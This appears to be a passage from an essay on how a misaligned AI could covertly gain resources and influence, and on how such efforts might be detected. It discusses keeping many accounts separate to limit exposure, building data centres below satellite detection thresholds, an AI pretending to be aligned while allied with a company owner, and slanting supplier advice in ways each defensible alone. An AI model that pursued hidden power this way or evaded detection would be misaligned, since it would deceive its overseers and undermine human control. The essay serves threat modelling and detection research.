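*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* makes a similar argument about AI agreements, using the "covert adversary" model developed by the computer scientists Aumann and Lindell. A single failure exposes an attacker who must stay hidden, while one who doesn't mind being seen can keep trying. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection, multiplied by the loss from getting caught, exceeds the expected gain. MIRI adds that defenders can keep stacking layers of detection against an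 attacker who must stay hidden.

Both sources discuss operators under inspection, who have a lot to lose. An AI that expects its developer to replace it next month has much less to lose, so the same chance of detection might not deter it. Defenders also cannot add layers around accounts they don't know exist.

Independence can fail in two ways, with opposite effects. In the first, the accounts may all go unnoticed for the same reason, as ledger entries do when nobody has the job of reading them. In the extreme case, the 1% is the chance that someone starts checking for AIs posing as customers, so there is a 99% chance that all the accounts stay hidden, however many there are.

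Finding one account can lead investigators to others that share a server, a payment account or a human helper. The table assumes that each of 100 accounts has an independent 1% chance of exposure, and that discovering one immediately reveals every account that shares its infrastructure.

| Arrangement | Chance of any exposure in a year | Average number of accounts exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 separate accounts | 63% | 1 |
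| 10 groups of 10 | 63% | About 10 |
| One group of 100 | 63% | 63 |

Keeping accounts separate greatly reduces how much the first discovery reveals, though it doesn't make that discovery any less likely. It also takes more resources, because each account needs its own identity, connection and perhaps its own helper, and the AI must avoid moving money directly between accounts. The North Korean workers instead had laptops from dozens of companies sent to one house, where a single raid exposed them all.

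The AI will probably have to pool its resources at some point, for example to pay for a large training run. A bitcoin payment that draws on many addresses would link them publicly. The same AI also runs all the accounts, and its habits may reveal the connection. After researchers recognised the agents' odd names and phrases on the German wiki, a search for the same patterns found other sites within hours.

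However, investigators will look for connected accounts only if they understand what they have found. A bank that closes one account for suspected fraud may never realize that an AI was using it, and the AI could accept the loss and keep using its other accounts.

### Where hiding stops working

Computing power is the hardest of these resources to hide in large quantities. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) considers how international inspectors might find secret data centres. Satellites can reliably spot sites, mainly by their cooling equipment, if they use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips. Smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings, and there are many more candidates to check.

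An AI that began with one eight-chip server and doubled its hardware every 30 days would reach 10,000 chips in about ten months. If it doubled every year, it would take more than ten years.

If each copy of a model needed 16 chips, the AI could run 625 copies on 10,000 chips, each doing several jobs at once. They could write programs, run scams or talk to thousands of people. But the AI could not train a leading model on that many chips in any reasonable time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projects that, on current trends, the largest training run in two years could use the equivalent of about 2.5 million H100s. That would fill 250 sites of 10,000 chips each, the largest size that might escape detection by satellite. Even if each site had only a 1% chance of being exposed in a year, the chance that all 250 stayed hidden for that year would be about 8%.

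The chips would also be hard to obtain quietly. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. The other 4.5 million include about 1.1 million attributed to China and many owned by smaller known companies. If one chip counts as roughly one H100, the AI would need more than half of those 4.5 million. It could acquire a few thousand far more easily.

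Electricity use sets a similar limit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. A government might be able to supply that in secret, but an AI working through a few front companies probably could not. The reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts. This limit is loosening, though, because the computing that chips deliver per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. At that rate, a 10-megawatt site could hold about ten times as much computing power in five years as it does today.

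Epoch AI researchers quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* say that smaller data centres could already add up to a significant total. They add that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not reveal who is using it, because companies sometimes keep rental agreements secret. An AI could therefore also use part of a large, well-known site unnoticed.

Signs of accumulation can be early or observable without being both. Renting a few servers is an early step but hard to observe. A very large training run is easy to observe, but an AI that could pay for one would already control a great deal of money.

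Detection can even get harder as the danger grows. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that inspectors would have the best chance of spotting an underwater data centre during construction, by watching the few firms that make the pressure vessels and the ships that lay power cables. Finding it after completion would be much harder, although maintenance trips might reveal it. According to the paper, an ordinary industrial building would be an easier disguise, because deliveries and staff would attract no attention. Inspectors who missed the construction of either might not get as good a chance later.

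### Influence gained lawfully

An AI would not need hidden chips if its owner willingly bought it more computing power. Turchin considers this kind of AI the main competitor of one that has escaped. It pretends to be aligned and makes a pact with the owner of a large AI company to help each other gain power. The company can legally raise money, build data centres and lobby governments. Its contracts and accounts would be accurate, so auditors could read all of them without learning that the AI had aims of its own.

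Turchin suggests some outward signs of such a pact, including billionaires telling the public that they want superintelligence, that its risks are acceptable and that rival projects are irresponsible. These are poor indicators, because an owner not influenced by an AI would also have commercial reasons to make these claims.

A trusted adviser could gain influence without owning anything. *The AI Risk Spectrum* uses King Lear to illustrate what AI researchers call a treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to stop pretending. Lear divides his kingdom according to how much his daughters claim to love him. The two elder daughters flatter him and receive everything, and he banishes the youngest for answering plainly. Lear gives up his power by choice and in open court, but the witnesses cannot tell from the daughters' speeches what they will do.

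Ordinary competition could have much the same result without any pact or flattery. *Noah, AI and Gradual Disempowerment* discusses a paper arguing that decision-makers will face pressure to reduce human involvement in work and government, and that those who refuse will lose out to those who don't. Companies that profit from the change can then use their wealth to push for policies that extend it. A misaligned AI in such a company could gain authority by being good at its job, and giving it that authority would look like what everyone else was doing with AI.

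Even lawful gains can provoke a response if they are large enough. A commenter on *Superintelligence 8* imagines a trading AI that acquires trillions of dollars in assets. Another replies that the world would close its electronic stock markets and make buyers sign papers in person rather than let one trader become so dominant. That is probably right about an AI with one enormous account, but it is less reassuring about an AI that advises thousands of companies and has no assets in its own name.

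Some lawful ways of gaining influence are also legitimate. In response to *Can the AI afford to wait?*, a commenter suggests that an AI might trade with people, ask for legal rights or argue openly for its values. These strategies involve admitting that its aims differ from people's, a fact that a secretive adviser would hide. Treating every gain in an AI's influence as a sign of danger could discourage AIs from being open.

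A secretive AI adviser might leave a pattern across many decisions. Suppose it recommends suppliers for 1,000 purchases a year, choosing each time between two equally good candidates, one of which would help the AI's own plans. An unbiased adviser would choose the supplier that helps those plans about 500 times, and chance would seldom shift the total by more than about 30. If the AI chose it 550 times, chance would be an unlikely explanation. With only 100 purchases, the same bias would produce 55 choices instead of 50, which could easily be chance.

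Nobody could detect this bias from a single recommendation, because each one would be defensible. An investigator would also have to know which suppliers helped the AI, and so would need some idea of its plans. The company would have the purchasing records needed for the test, but little reason to run it while the advice was making money.
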